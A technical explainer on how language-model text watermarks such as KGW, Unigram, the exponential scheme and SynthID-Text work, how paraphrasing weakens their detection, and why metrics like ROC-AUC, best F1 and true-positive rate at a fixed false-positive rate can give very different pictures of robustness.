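# Evaluating text watermarks under paraphrase attacks: error rates, attackers and fair comparison

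## How a text watermark is written, detected and weakened by paraphrase

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's output. The text reads normally, but a detector, a program with a secret key, can test for the pattern and so recognise the model's work. Early watermarks altered finished text, for instance by swapping synonyms. Most current schemes add the pattern as the model chooses each word.

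Interest in watermarking grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Teachers and moderators wanted to identify machine-written text, and AI developers wanted to keep it out of the data used to train new models. By October 2024 Google was watermarking the replies of its Gemini chatbot, as Dathathri, See and colleagues reported in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). The main alternatives are classifiers trained to distinguish human from machine prose and archives of everything a model has written. Classifiers need no help from the model's developer, but they do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Archives raise privacy problems. Watermarking requires the developer's cooperation, but its false-alarm rate can, at least in principle, be calculated from the scheme itself, without depending on a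 sample of human writing used to train a classifier.

In a paraphrase attack, someone rewords watermarked text, by hand or with a second language model, and tries to keep its meaning while evading the detector. The attacker usually knows that a watermark exists but does not have the key. Ordinary editing can also make the detector miss a watermark, even when the editor does not intend to deceive anyone.

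### Tokens, probabilities and the secret key

Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Hello, world!" might split into four of them. The full set of tokens that a model can use is its vocabulary: 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA models, about 50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2. At each step the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

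p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

Here l_k is the logit of token k. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

A watermark scheme changes the random draw that picks each next word. Several words often fit about equally well, and a reader can't know which one chance would have picked. The scheme replaces some of the randomness with pseudorandom numbers, which look random to an outsider but which anyone with the secret key can recompute. The detector recomputes them and checks whether the words in the text match them more often than expected by chance.

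Watermarking only works where the model has a real choice of next token. After "Barack" the next token is almost certainly "Obama", and a scheme that forbade it would damage the text. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. A scheme has more room to embed a watermark when entropy is high, and no room when it is zero.

### The KGW scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme that most later work uses as its baseline. It goes by the initials of its first three authors, KGW. To produce each token, it runs through these steps:

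1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. A hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random, takes the previous token and the secret key. The resulting number seeds a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
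5. Softmax converts the altered logits into probabilities, and the program draws the token.

The next position has a new previous token, so it gets a new seed and a new green list. The hash can also use several previous tokens, and the number of tokens it uses is called the context width, h.

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its probability by e^δ before rescaling (*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, 2024). Suppose γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, so the multiplier is about 7.4. Green tokens that held 25% of the probability then hold about 71%, while a red token that held 99% still holds about 93%. The bias is strong where many words would fit and weak where one word is nearly certain, which keeps the damage to the text small.

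The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position from the key and the preceding token, and counts how many tokens are green. Call the count |s| and the length of the text T. Unwatermarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and the detector measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (|s| − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens has 30 more than expected, which gives z ≈ 4.9.

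Because the bias δ does not appear in the formula, a developer can use a strong bias for essays and a weak one for code while running the same detector on both. A larger δ makes the mark easier to find but lowers text quality somewhat.

The scheme works very well on unaltered text. In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, write about 500 continuations of news articles, each about 200 tokens long, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. The detector, set to flag any text with z above 4, caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy because the model was reciting a memorised passage or filling in a rigid format, such as a list of dates and times.

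### Detection as a hypothesis test

A z-score can be used as evidence in a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the text is unwatermarked, meaning that whoever produced it did so with no knowledge of the green lists, so each token is green with probability γ by chance. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. It is about 3 in 100,000 for z = 4 and about 5 in 10 million for z = 4.9.

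A p-value of 3 in 100,000, which corresponds to z = 4, is the expected rate of false alarms at that threshold. A service that checks a million innocent texts against it should wrongly flag about 30 of them. The p-value is not the probability that a human wrote a flagged text, which also depends on how common watermarked text is among the texts tested. The p-value calculation assumes that tokens are green or red independently of one another, and repetitive text breaks this assumption.

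*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) treats detector design as a trade-off between two errors. A type I error flags text that carries no watermark, and a type II error misses text that does. In KGW, the type I error rate follows from γ, the threshold and the assumed independence of the tokens, so the developer can estimate it before generating any text. The type II error rate depends on the base model, δ, the entropy and length of the text, and any later changes to the text. Paraphrasing raises the type II error rate because it lowers the scores of watermarked texts towards those of unwatermarked texts, but it does not raise the scores of unwatermarked texts.

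### Other ways to carry the mark

Unigram, from *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023), is KGW with the context removed. The key alone fixes a single green list, which applies at every position in every text. The detector counts green tokens and computes the same z as in KGW. The list is harder to keep secret, because anyone who collects enough of the model's output can start to guess which words are on it. Zhao and colleagues accept that risk for the sake of robustness and suggest changing the list from time to time.

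The exponential scheme, also known as the Gumbel scheme, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but alters how each token is drawn from them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised it while at OpenAI. His *Theory and AI Alignment* describes replacing some of the randomness in sampling with the output of a pseudorandom function. The key and the last few tokens determine a secret number r_v between 0 and 1 for every token v in the vocabulary, and the program picks the token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v.

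Suppose the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and their secret numbers are 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The resulting values are about 0.16, 0.81 and 0.006, so the second token is chosen. The secret numbers decide between the two plausible tokens, and the implausible one is rejected despite having the highest secret number. Averaged over all possible secret numbers, each token appears with exactly the probability the model gave it, so on average the scheme does not distort the text as KGW's bias does.

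To detect the mark, the program adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens of the text. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact distribution of this sum for unwatermarked text, in which each token contributes 1 on average. A watermarked token contributes 1.5 on average if the model gave it a probability of 50%, but only 1 if the model gave it a probability of 100%. Here too, the evidence comes only from positions where more than one token was possible.

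Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, choose tokens the same way but take the secret numbers from a long key sequence drawn up in advance. Each position in the text uses the next entry, whatever the preceding words were. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two versions. The detector isn't given the entry at which a text began, so it slides the text along the key sequence to find the best fit, and one variant also allows for inserted and deleted tokens. The detector then repeats the search with thousands of fresh random keys. The p-value is essentially the share of those keys that fit the text at least as well as the real one.

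Google's scheme, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a tournament. A hash of the last four tokens and the key seeds a set of functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1. With three functions, for example, the program draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher value under the first function advances, with ties settled at random. The second function decides the next round, the third decides the final, and the winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. The detector averages the values of the text's tokens over all functions. Unwatermarked text should average one half. When two different tokens meet in the first round, the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four, because it has a value of 0 only if both tokens do. If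 both candidates are the same token, the match adds no evidence. Later rounds add less evidence because each round uses up some of the available entropy.

Sentence-level schemes put the watermark in the meaning of sentences rather than in the choice of words. *SemStamp* (2023) uses an encoder, a neural network that maps sentences to points in a space, placing those with similar meanings close together. Random planes divide this space into regions. The region of the previous sentence determines which regions are valid for the next one, and the model generates candidate sentences until one falls in a valid region. The detector counts valid sentences and applies a z-test to the count. *k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the random planes with clusters, because a random plane may separate two sentences that mean nearly the same thing. *SimMark* (2025) bases the watermark on how similar consecutive sentences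 are.

These schemes are sensible because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. But a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. A passage of 200 tokens may contain only ten sentences, and a z-test on ten items may fail if the paraphrase removes the watermark from a few of them.

### Why rewording weakens the signal

Suppose a paraphraser replaces one word in a text marked with KGW. The new token was chosen without the key, so it is green only by chance, with probability γ. The next token is also affected, even if it is unchanged, because its green list depended on the old word and the detector now builds a different list from the new word. With a context width of h, one replacement can spoil the evidence at h + 1 positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this attack amplification and recommend a short context for that reason. A long context, however, makes the lists much harder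 for an outsider to reconstruct.

Let s be the share of positions where both the token and its whole context survive paraphrasing. Those positions keep their excess of green tokens, and the others fall back to the chance rate, so the expected z-score after paraphrasing is about s times the original. If a paraphraser replaces 30% of the tokens at random, a text that started at z = 4.9 ends up roughly as follows.

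| Green list depends on | Tokens that must survive together | Positions still marked | Expected z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key alone (Unigram) | 1 | 70% | 3.4 | 0.0003 |
| the previous token (KGW, h = 1) | 2 | 49% | 2.4 | 0.008 |
| the previous four tokens (KGW, h = 4) | 5 | 17% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

This agrees with the proof by Zhao and colleagues that Unigram withstands about twice as many edits as KGW. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase watermarked continuations of Wikipedia text, with the detection threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts. The detectors caught every watermarked passage under both schemes before paraphrasing, but afterwards they caught 87% under Unigram and 57% under KGW.

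Fernandez and colleagues got a different ordering. They replaced 30% of tokens at random, as in the table, and set the false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000. With δ = 3, the detector caught 20% of the altered texts when the list was fixed and 30% when it depended on the previous token. The fixed list was already behind before the alteration, at 58% against 77%. Part of the reason is probably their scoring rule, which counts each combination of context and token only once, so with a fixed list only the distinct tokens of a text are scored. The calculation of surviving tokens is correct, but it describes only one part of a scheme's performance.

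Aaronson's version of the exponential scheme and SynthID-Text both hash the preceding tokens, so, as with KGW, replacing one word can also disrupt detection at the positions after it. Kuditipudi and colleagues use a key sequence instead, so a replaced word affects only its own position. On 35-token texts from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, their detector still reached p ≤ 0.01 after random edits had corrupted 40 to 50% of the tokens.

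Sentence-level schemes have a similar weakness. If a paraphraser splits one sentence into two, the sentence after them has a new predecessor and probably a new set of valid regions. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that the number of sentences changed in most of them. GPT-3.5 paraphrasing reduced the share of SemStamp texts detected, at a false-positive rate of 5%, from 91% to 22%. Their scheme borrows the remedy of Kuditipudi and colleagues by matching the sentences against a fixed secret sequence, so that no sentence depends on its neighbour.

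Random replacement is a harsher test than it looks because the changes fall evenly across the text. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that for a context of four tokens, replacing just 20% of the tokens would be enough to evade detection, since every run of five could then contain a change. Real paraphrasers change text less evenly. They recast one clause and copy the next, and they keep names, technical terms and stock phrases. Wherever a run of tokens longer than the context width is unchanged, the detector rebuilds the original green lists and finds the original excess of green tokens. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) argue from this in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that an attacker without the key cannot be sure of removing the watermark unless the new version shares no such run with the old one.

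Kuditipudi and colleagues translated a watermarked passage on health policy from English into French and back. The text clearly changed, but the phrase "harder and more expensive than ever to get socialized medicine" came back word for word. The watermark was still detectable in the first 50 tokens of the new version, with a p-value of 0.0002 or less. Much less survived translation through Russian.

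The watermark signal that survives paraphrase accumulates with text length. The z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so if paraphrase halves the signal per token, a text must be four times as long to reach the same z-score. Paraphrase therefore tends to increase the amount of text needed for detection, and a short text may not have enough tokens.

Theory cannot predict how much of a watermark survives a given paraphrase, so it has to be measured. Zhao and colleagues prove robustness against attackers who make a limited number of edits, but they acknowledge that an unwatermarked model can change many words while keeping the meaning. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued in their first paper that an attacker with a paraphraser as good as the watermarked model would not need the watermarked model. That may well be true, but it concerns the attacker's motives and gives no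 estimate of how many paraphrases a detector will miss.

An evaluation has to measure both the share of watermarked texts a detector catches after paraphrasing and the share of unmarked texts it wrongly flags. A detector that flagged every text would catch every paraphrase but be useless, and people who never used the model could be accused of using it. Some researchers combine the two rates in ROC-AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Others fix the false-positive rate at a low value and report the true-positive rate there.

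## From detector scores to ROC-AUC and true-positive rates

Researchers test a detector on two sets of texts, one watermarked and one unwatermarked (the negatives). For a robustness test, they paraphrase the watermarked texts first. The detector then gives every text a score. After paraphrasing, the scores of the two sets usually overlap, and the common measures of detection describe that overlap in different ways.

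Suppose five negatives score −1.1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.1, and five paraphrased watermarked texts score 0.5, 1.2, 1.8, 2.6 and 3.4. The detector flags every text above its threshold, so a lower threshold flags more watermarked texts but also more negatives.

| Threshold | Watermarked texts flagged (TPR) | Negatives flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 40% |

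The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts where the detector flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. If the scores were unrelated to the watermark, the curve would be close to a diagonal line.

ROC-AUC is the area under this curve. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The area also equals the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random negative, which is how *Signature vs. Substance* (Guo, Smith and Uchendu, 2025) defines it. A tie counts as half. The example has 25 pairs of a watermarked text and a negative, and the watermarked text scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.84.

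### Equal AUC, unequal detection

Two detectors can have the same AUC and still catch very different shares of watermarked texts at a strict threshold. Suppose the scores of negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as KGW's z-scores roughly do. Suppose the scores of paraphrased watermarked texts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between a watermarked score and a negative score is then also normal, with mean μ and variance 1 + σ². The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

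AUC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. One negative in a hundred scores above 2.33, so that threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The share of watermarked texts above it is:

TPR at 1% FPR = Φ((μ − 2.33) / σ)

The three detectors below all have an AUC of 0.90.

| Spread of watermarked scores (σ) | Mean of watermarked scores (μ) | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
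|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 62% | 4% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 4.05 | 82% | 72% |

With σ = 0.5, paraphrase has weakened the watermark in every text by a similar amount. Nearly all the texts score a little above the typical negative, but very few score as high as the top 1% of negatives. With σ = 3, some texts have kept most of their watermark and others have lost it. About 9% of the watermarked texts score below the average negative, which lowers the AUC, but most of the rest are easy to detect. A paraphraser that copies long passages from some texts and thoroughly rewrites others could produce a spread like this.

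A high AUC can hide poor detection at low false-positive rates because AUC averages the true-positive rate equally over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Nobody would use a detector that flagged half of all unwatermarked texts, yet performance at that setting counts as much as performance at a 1% false-positive rate. The part of the curve below 1% can add at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector could have an AUC of almost 0.99 and still detect no watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

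Even without paraphrase, a detector with a high AUC can miss most watermarked text at a low false-positive rate. In their *AliMark* experiments, Li and colleagues used OPT-1.3B to continue web text from the C4 dataset, with human-written text as negatives. The sentence-level scheme k-SemStamp had an AUC of 0.993 on the unaltered continuations. Its detector caught 91% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 23% at 1%.

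### Accuracy and best F1

Accuracy is the share of all texts, watermarked or not, that the detector classifies correctly. If a fraction π of the texts carry a watermark, then

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

Accuracy depends on the threshold, which sets the true-positive and false-positive rates, and on π, the share of test texts that are watermarked. A detector that catches 20% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of negatives has an accuracy of 59.5% when half the test set is watermarked. When only 5% is watermarked, the same detector's accuracy is just over 95%, barely better than the 95% a program would get by never flagging anything.

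The F1 score combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are watermarked:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of watermarked texts flagged, FP the number of negatives flagged, and FN the number of watermarked texts missed. Like accuracy, F1 depends on the share of watermarked texts in the test. Most watermark papers report "best F1", the highest F1 that any threshold achieves on the test data. Researchers choose that threshold after seeing which texts are watermarked, which a real user cannot do.

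The threshold with the best F1 also often has a false-positive rate too high for practical use. In the example with ten texts, the best F1 is 0.83 at a threshold of 0.3, where the detector flags two of the five negatives. In the normal model with σ = 1, the best F1 on a balanced test set is about 0.82, at a false-positive rate of about 24%.

Even a useless detector can reach an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced test set, because flagging every text gives a precision of 50% and a true-positive rate of 100%. A detector whose best F1 is 0.67 is therefore barely better, by this measure, than one that ignores the scores, though 0.67 may look respectable.

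### Measures for strict thresholds

The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is a more practical measure. The researcher sets the threshold so that a chosen share of negatives, often 1%, scores above it, and reports the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches. This rate does not depend on the mix of watermarked and unwatermarked texts, but it describes only one point on the ROC curve, and detectors can rank differently at another. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports three points for watermarks in open-source models, tested on LLaMA-3-8B. At a false-positive rate of 10%, its own method caught 99.5% of watermarked texts and the weakest baseline caught 84.0%. At 0.1%, the figures were 78.1% and 25.8%.

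The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate also depends on very few texts. With 500 negatives, 1% is five texts, so the five or six highest-scoring negatives determine the threshold. A different sample could move the threshold considerably.

Partial AUC is a compromise common in medical testing but rare in work on watermarks. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate, usually divided by that rate to give an average true-positive rate. In the normal model with σ = 1, the average true-positive rate is about 21% over false-positive rates up to 1%, compared with 30% at 1% itself. Partial AUC ignores the part of the curve that nobody would use, but readers need to know the cutoff and how the researchers rescaled the area. It also depends on the same handful of high-scoring negatives as the true-positive rate at the cutoff.

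The detector converts each score into a p-value. The median p-value of the watermarked texts is the false-positive rate at which the detector catches half of them. In the normal model, this median is 0.08 for σ = 0.5, 0.04 for σ = 1 and 0.00003 for σ = 3.

*MarkTune* (2025) reports p-values because neither AUC nor the true-positive rate at 1% describes detection at very low false-positive rates. On unedited text from Qwen3-4B, the existing scheme GaussMark had a median p-value of about 0.00012. It caught 48% of texts at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, just under half because the median was slightly above that rate. *MarkTune*'s own scheme had a median of about 0.0000013 and caught 80%. The median does not show how badly the detector does on the half of the texts with higher p-values, which may have lost the watermark completely after paraphrase. It is also accurate only if the formula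 used to calculate the p-values is accurate.

Papers about attacks often report an attack success rate instead. *MarkSec* (2026) calculates it as the share of initially flagged texts that the detector misses after the attack. This isolates the attack's effect, but it can make a nearly useless watermark look robust. If a detector caught only 10 of 100 texts before paraphrase and still caught 9 of them afterward, the attack success rate would be 10%. The false-positive rate affects this measure only through the detection threshold.

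### One paraphrase test under four measures

A paraphrase test in Liu and Bu's *Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models* (2024) shows how far the measures can diverge. They had OPT-6.7B, an open model that Meta released in 2022, continue news articles for about 200 tokens, and used the human-written continuations as negatives. The AUC and F1 figures in the table below match those they report elsewhere for texts paraphrased by GPT-3.5. Both models are old now, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

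| Scheme | ROC-AUC | Best F1 | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Bu's adaptive scheme | 0.981 | 0.932 | 94.9% | 77.9% |
| Unigram | 0.964 | 0.904 | 89.6% | 67.0% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, edit-tolerant version | 0.881 | 0.801 | 73.1% | 25.7% |
| KGW, list set by one previous token | 0.874 | 0.815 | 65.3% | 19.8% |
| KGW, list set by two previous tokens | 0.769 | 0.728 | 45.5% | 17.9% |

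In the original table, Liu and Bu mistakenly headed both true-positive columns "1%", but a detector cannot have two different true-positive rates at the same false-positive rate on the same data. Their text gives the false-positive rates as 1% and 10%, in that order. In the normal model with σ = 1, an AUC of 0.874 implies a true-positive rate of 24% at a false-positive rate of 1%, 49% at 5% and 63% at 10%. KGW's reported true-positive rates of 19.8% and 65.3% are close to the values for 1% and 10%, which supports the rates given in the text.

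At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector missed four out of five watermarked texts, although an AUC of 0.874 and an F1 of 0.815 make KGW look fairly robust to the paraphrase. The F1 must come from a much looser threshold that flagged more than 10% of the human-written texts. At any threshold that flags 10% or fewer, the detector catches at most 65.3% of watermarked texts, which would give an F1 of only 0.79 on a balanced test set even with no false positives.

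Here the measures mostly agree on the order of the schemes. The exception is KGW with one previous token, which beats the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues on best F1 but loses to it on every other measure. Larger reversals also occur. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2024) tested a scheme that takes its green list from the topic of the prompt. The test used 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked texts from Google's Gemma-7B, paraphrased with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model.

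| Scheme, after DIPPER | ROC-AUC | Best F1 | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0.911 | 0.851 | 76.6% | 3.4% |
| Topic-based scheme | 0.871 | 0.811 | 61.2% | 19.6% |
| KGW | 0.825 | 0.773 | 56.8% | 5.2% |

Unigram is the best of these schemes on three measures and the worst at a false-positive rate of 1%. This pattern resembles the normal model with a small σ, but a few negatives with unusually high scores would also produce it. Because Unigram's green list never changes, a negative that happens to repeat several green words could score highly. The topic-based scheme's advantage at 1% is less certain than it looks, because Nemecek and colleagues gave its detector the correct topic in this test and because the threshold depended on about five negatives.

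Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in text from OPT-1.3B paraphrased with DIPPER. SimMark had a higher AUC (0.891) than PMark (0.842), another sentence-level scheme. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, SimMark's detector detected 1.2% of the paraphrased texts and PMark's detected 28.6%.

Readers can sometimes check an AUC against a true-positive rate. A ROC curve never falls as the false-positive rate rises, so the AUC must be at least 0.95 times the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5%. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested UPV, a scheme that relies on trained neural networks, on text that GPT-4.1-mini had translated into Chinese and back. It reports a true-positive rate of 92.8% at a false-positive rate of 5%, which implies an AUC of at least 0.88, but the reported AUC is 0.858. The two figures therefore can't come from the same ROC curve. One possible explanation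 is that UPV's scores take only a few distinct values, so that no threshold gave exactly 5% and the real false-positive rate was higher. In the same experiments, after a thorough rewrite, UPV had a higher true-positive rate than KGW at a false-positive rate of 1% (44.5% against 29.0%) but a lower AUC. Because of the inconsistency in UPV's figures, this reversal is less trustworthy than the one with Gemma-7B.

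### The case for AUC, and the reply

AUC uses every score in the test, so it varies less from sample to sample than a figure that depends on five negatives. Unlike accuracy and F1, it does not depend on the proportion of watermarked texts in the test. It suits early research, when nobody yet knows what the detector will be for or how many false positives its users could accept.

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) adds that AUC helps explain a low true-positive rate. If many negatives get the highest possible score, the threshold for a low false-positive rate must be at the top of the scale, and the true-positive rate can fall to zero even though most watermarked texts score well above most negatives. A true-positive rate near zero with an AUC well above 0.5 indicates what the paper calls a calibration failure. If the AUC is also near 0.5, the scores no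 longer separate watermarked texts from negatives, and the failure is one of detection.

ROC-AUC avoids choosing one false-positive rate by weighting all rates equally, but that is also a choice, and few users would make it. Like AUC, the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't depend on the mix of watermarked and unwatermarked texts. If 3% of unwatermarked texts get the highest possible score, no threshold can keep the false-positive rate at or below 1% and still catch any watermarked texts. Calling this a "calibration failure" understates the problem, because the developer would have to change the scoring rule, exclude that kind of text or accept more false positives.

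AUC is useful alongside a true-positive rate but is a poor substitute for one. Guo and colleagues tested four schemes with OPT-1.3B and reported only AUC and ROC curves with linear axes. KGW's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.80 after paraphrasing by a LLaMA-3 model, and to 0.52 after translation into French and back. An AUC of 0.52 means the scores barely separate watermarked from unwatermarked text. An AUC of 0.80 is much less informative because, in the normal model, it is compatible with a true-positive rate of less than 1% (σ = 0.5) or of 54% (σ = 3) at a false-positive rate of 1%.

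### From error rates to wrong accusations

The probability that a flagged text is watermarked also depends on the base rate, the share of watermarked texts among those tested.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 documents, of which 500 are paraphrased watermarked texts. The detector has a true-positive rate of 20%, about the same as KGW's in Liu and Bu's test, and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 100 of the 500 watermarked documents and misses the other 400. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 documents without a watermark. Only 51% of the 195 flagged documents are watermarked, so an accusation based on the flag alone would be wrong about half the time.

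A looser threshold makes a larger share of the accusations false. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the same detector has a true-positive rate of 65.3%, so it would catch about 327 watermarked documents. It would also flag 950 unwatermarked ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged documents would be watermarked.

A flag multiplies the odds that a document is watermarked by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. With rates of 20% and 1%, that ratio is 20. If 500 of 10,000 documents are watermarked, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 20:19. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a document is not watermarked, because the detector leaves 80% of watermarked documents and 99% of the others unflagged.

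### Choosing an error rate for a use

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), a study of the EU's AI Act, describes the trade-off between false positives and missed watermarks as a long-standing dilemma in signal detection theory. The right balance depends on what happens to a text after the detector flags it.

In a classroom, a false positive can lead to a wrongful accusation, and teachers test the same students repeatedly. If the false-positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, a student who submits 20 honest essays has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 0.2%. The relevant measure is therefore the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, together with an estimate of how many essays are watermarked. Nemecek and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, published error rates and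 an appeals process.

A court usually examines one disputed text, so that text's p-value is more useful to it than an average over many texts. The court also needs to know how often a paraphrased watermarked text would get a similar score, and what other evidence there is. Huo and colleagues warn that a detection is a statistical signal and doesn't prove who wrote a text.

If a platform checks a million unwatermarked posts a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false flags. That may be tolerable if the platform only labels the post or sends it for a second check, but not if it deletes the post or suspends the account. The problem grows if the detector also tries to identify which user generated a text, because it then makes many comparisons and any of them can succeed by chance. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that for some designs the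 false-positive rate rises sharply when there are many possible users or the texts are short. With 1,000 independent keys, each comparison would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 to keep the total at 1%.

Developers who remove AI-written text from training data can accept many more false positives, because each one only loses them a usable document. With KGW's results in Liu and Bu's test, raising the false-positive rate to 10% would increase the share of paraphrased watermarked texts removed from 20% to 65%, but would also remove a tenth of the good data. That could be sensible if data is plentiful. The developer should still check which documents the filter removes, since false positives that cluster in one kind of writing would skew the data. For this use, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5% or 10% is more informative than the one at 0.1%.

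### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

AUC is still the most common measure, but on unaltered text it often can't distinguish good schemes. *Look It Up* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.998 for all three variants of its scheme. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) compares a faster version of KGW with the original at several settings of the bias δ, and both have an AUC of 1.00 at δ = 5. These equal AUCs don't show whether the two versions differ at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

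Many papers now also report a true-positive rate, but at different false-positive rates. Li and colleagues and Huo and colleagues give results at 1% and 5%, and Nemecek and colleagues at 1% and 10%. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) uses 5% and calls it relevant to deployment, which is true of data filtering but hard to defend for accusing individuals. Even 1%, the strictest rate in these paraphrase tests, is high for a classroom.

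*Learning to Watermark* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses two different false-positive rates in a single table. It reports KGW's true-positive rate on text from OPT-6.7B as 99.8% before paraphrase, at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 91.0% after DIPPER, at a false-positive rate of 10%. Comparing the two figures directly would underestimate the damage from paraphrase, because the second test allowed five times as many false positives.

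Other papers fix the threshold instead of the false-positive rate. *CORE-BREW* (2026) normally evaluates each method at its default or recommended threshold and reports both error rates. This shows how the software performs as supplied, but a method can appear to detect more simply because its default threshold is looser. *ChainMark* (2026) repeats its comparison after setting the schemes' thresholds from the scores of unwatermarked text, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. *MarkSec* also aims for 1%, but states that it did not separately measure the false-positive rate on its test texts.

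These differences also affect the true-positive rate, since a detector that actually flags 3% of negatives will catch more watermarked texts than one that flags 1%. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) criticises text watermarking research for concentrating on true positives and neglecting false ones. It reports that when earlier work set thresholds for very low false-positive rates, the actual rates were far higher than stated.

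## Setting the threshold and checking the false-positive rate

Researchers can calculate a detection threshold from the mathematics of a watermark scheme or choose it by running the detector on a sample of unwatermarked text. With either method, the real false-positive rate can differ from the stated one.

A theoretical threshold can be set without a sample of text, so it can target false-positive rates too low to measure. For example, KGW's threshold of z = 4 has a nominal false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. Such a threshold is only right if real text behaves as the formula assumes.

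An empirical threshold is the score that a chosen share of the negatives exceeds. The same sample also gives each new text a calibrated p-value:

p = (1 + m) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of negatives and m is the number that score at least as high as the new text. The formula works for any distribution of scores, but only if the new text resembles the negatives. The p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so with 500 negatives the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

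A misplaced threshold distorts the measured detection rate most after paraphrase, because paraphrase leaves many watermarked texts with scores close to the threshold. In the normal model with σ = 1 and an AUC of 0.90, the detector catches 30% of paraphrased texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the threshold actually flags 3% of unwatermarked texts, the detector catches 47%, and the watermark looks much more robust than it is.

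### A million tests on Wikipedia

Before *Three Bricks*, researchers had checked false-positive rates on only about 500 negatives. Fernandez and colleagues tested the green-list scheme with γ = 0.25 and Aaronson's exponential scheme on 100,000 texts from the multilingual Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long. They ran each detector with ten different keys, which gave a million tests for each scheme at each context width. None of the texts were watermarked, so every detection was a false positive. They first used a z-test for both schemes.

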